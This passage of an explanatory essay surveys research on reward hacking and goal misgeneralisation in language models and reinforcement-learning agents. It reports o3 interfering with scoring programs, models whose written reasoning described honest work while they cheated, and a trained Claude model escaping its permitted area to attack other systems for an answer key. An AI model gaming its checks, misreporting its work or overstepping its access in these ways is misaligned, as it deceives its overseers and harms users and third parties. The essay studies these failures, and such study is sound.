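Nobody had rewarded the agent for following its partner. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as correct but underspecified, since several goals fit it. More varied training can help, for example with partners that are sometimes wrong, and it worked when Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment. But it is hard to foresee which variations will matter. They designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples provide little evidence of how common the problem is.

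### Cheating on a task the model can describe

Unlike the CoinRun agent, language models can answer questions about what their designers wanted, yet some of them still cheat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks. Instead of solving a task, o3 sometimes interfered with the scoring program or found the answer the program had stored.

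This happened in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks called HCAST. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (at least about 30% of runs). On one of those tasks, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function may have made cheating easier and brought it to mind. Human testers could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who did anything similar.

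METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, telling it to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference to how often it cheated. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

These were tests, so o3 received no reward for its scores. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn reward. Later experiments have examined training directly.

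In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking on the company's coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, the prompt described three ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them in most settings, because passing a test earned the reward even if the model had cheated.

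The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. One small model gave misaligned responses in 65% of trials of a test about framing a colleague, but its overall misalignment score was 12.8%. Two of the four models also became more misaligned after training on documents about the cheats, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this effect. Some of the increase in misalignment may therefore have come from the documents rather than the rewards.

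Cheating was still common in 2026. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended, and every model they tested did so in most of them. In one setting, the file describing one of several tasks was empty, and the scoring program checked little more than the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and then summarised an article that did not exist.

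They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training raised the rate of cheating by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings, which resembled the training tasks, and 43% elsewhere. Greater ability explains part of the rise, since before training some models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

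METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take a person eight hours or more. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR usually measures a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

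The most direct evidence about training comes from *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, in which Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its permitted area and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy whatever was grading it, yet it appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader. The slogan "reward is not the optimization target" implies that trained agents usually won't care about reward, but this one apparently did.

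### Whether the description guides the action

METR contrasts this behavior with older cases of reward hacking, such as an agent in a boat-racing game that had no general knowledge of the objects in the game. That agent could not have represented what its designers intended. A model that can describe what the user wanted has the intended concept in some form, so a missing concept does not explain why it cheats. The better explanation is that training reinforced whatever raised the score.

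METR asked its question after o3 had written its plan, so o3 could have judged the plan as an outside reviewer would. Its ten answers show that it can recognise cheating, but not that the concept was available to guide its choice when it made the plan. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

A model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what produces its actions. Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with a penalty for drifting from their starting point often cheated while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Such a model may also be able to write about the user's wishes without using them to choose its actions.

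But in some cases a model thought of cheating before it did so. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI model in training, which settled on a way to pass a test and ended its reasoning with "Let's hack." Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit a particular weakness substantially reduced the behaviour without ending it, although similar instructions had hardly affected o3. So an understanding of what the user wants can affect what at least some models do, but training has given something else more weight.

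*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that does not rely on what models say. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward a certain style of code and that the company's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. If the first copy then uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30% (made-up figures), the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

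They applied this to successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training, and the grader's advantage tended to grow as the run went on. To check the measure, they used an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model trained to cheat.

The result shows that beliefs about the grader affect what a model does, but it is less informative about the effect of the user's wishes. When the documents put users at odds with the company's leadership, the gap stayed near zero, which could mean that the two beliefs had equal and opposite effects or that neither had any effect.

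### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

Byrnes separates two faults that can produce an unwanted aim. In the first, the reward function rewards behaviour the designer didn't want, as when a coding task gives points to a model that replaces the tests. In the second, called goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the agent's learned values diverge from it in new situations. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* adds that the meaning of "reward hacking" has drifted recently, so the term alone doesn't show which fault someone means.

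Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong reward from a wrong goal by checking whether the behaviour still scores highly on the reward the agent was given, which it does only if the reward is wrong. The agent in CoinRun earned nothing by running past the coin, so its goal was wrong. The table applies this distinction to the other cases.

| Case | What training rewarded | Fault | Would a better-grounded reward have prevented it? |
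|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Getting the coin | Wrong goal | No, the reward already depended on the coin |
| The agent with the wrong guide | Visiting the spheres in the right order | Wrong goal | No |
| The Claude model trained on 80 flawed environments | High scores, including those won by cheating | Wrong reward, then a goal that spread to new situations | Probably |
| o3 in METR's tests | Not public, but probably some cheating | Probably the same | Probably |
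| InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting | Uncertain | Could be either | Only if raters had favoured such answers |

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed tips when someone asked how to steal from a shop. Shah and colleagues first suspected that the model had learned the wrong goal, because raters may have seen so few harmful questions that "be informative" matched nearly all their choices. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward itself was wrong. We would need to know what the raters chose to tell which explanation is correct.

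*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can also occur together. The Claude model's training environments rewarded cheating, which is the first fault. Its attacks in simulations unlike those environments show that what it learned carried over to new situations. If the reward had depended on whether the task was really done, training would not have reinforced cheating, and the good behaviour of the earlier version suggests that the attacks would not have followed.

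Such a reward is difficult to build. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it was repairing or removing environments that encourage misbehaviour. If another model watches for cheating and penalises it, the agent cannot distinguish a penalty for cheating from a penalty for being caught, just as the button press was the same for a real strawberry and a convincing plastic one. METR therefore prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program so that they can be fixed.

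Even with a perfect reward, no training score can rule out that an agent's goal is to do whatever the grader rewards. When Højmark and colleagues asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones, it answered 4. A model with this goal would have followed the note even if graders in training had always rewarded exactly what users wanted.

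Byrnes also describes how the remedies for the two faults conflict. The longer training fits an agent's values to its reward, the more likely the agent is to learn to exploit the reward's mistakes. Stopping earlier can prevent this, but the agent then keeps whatever correlates it has picked up by then.
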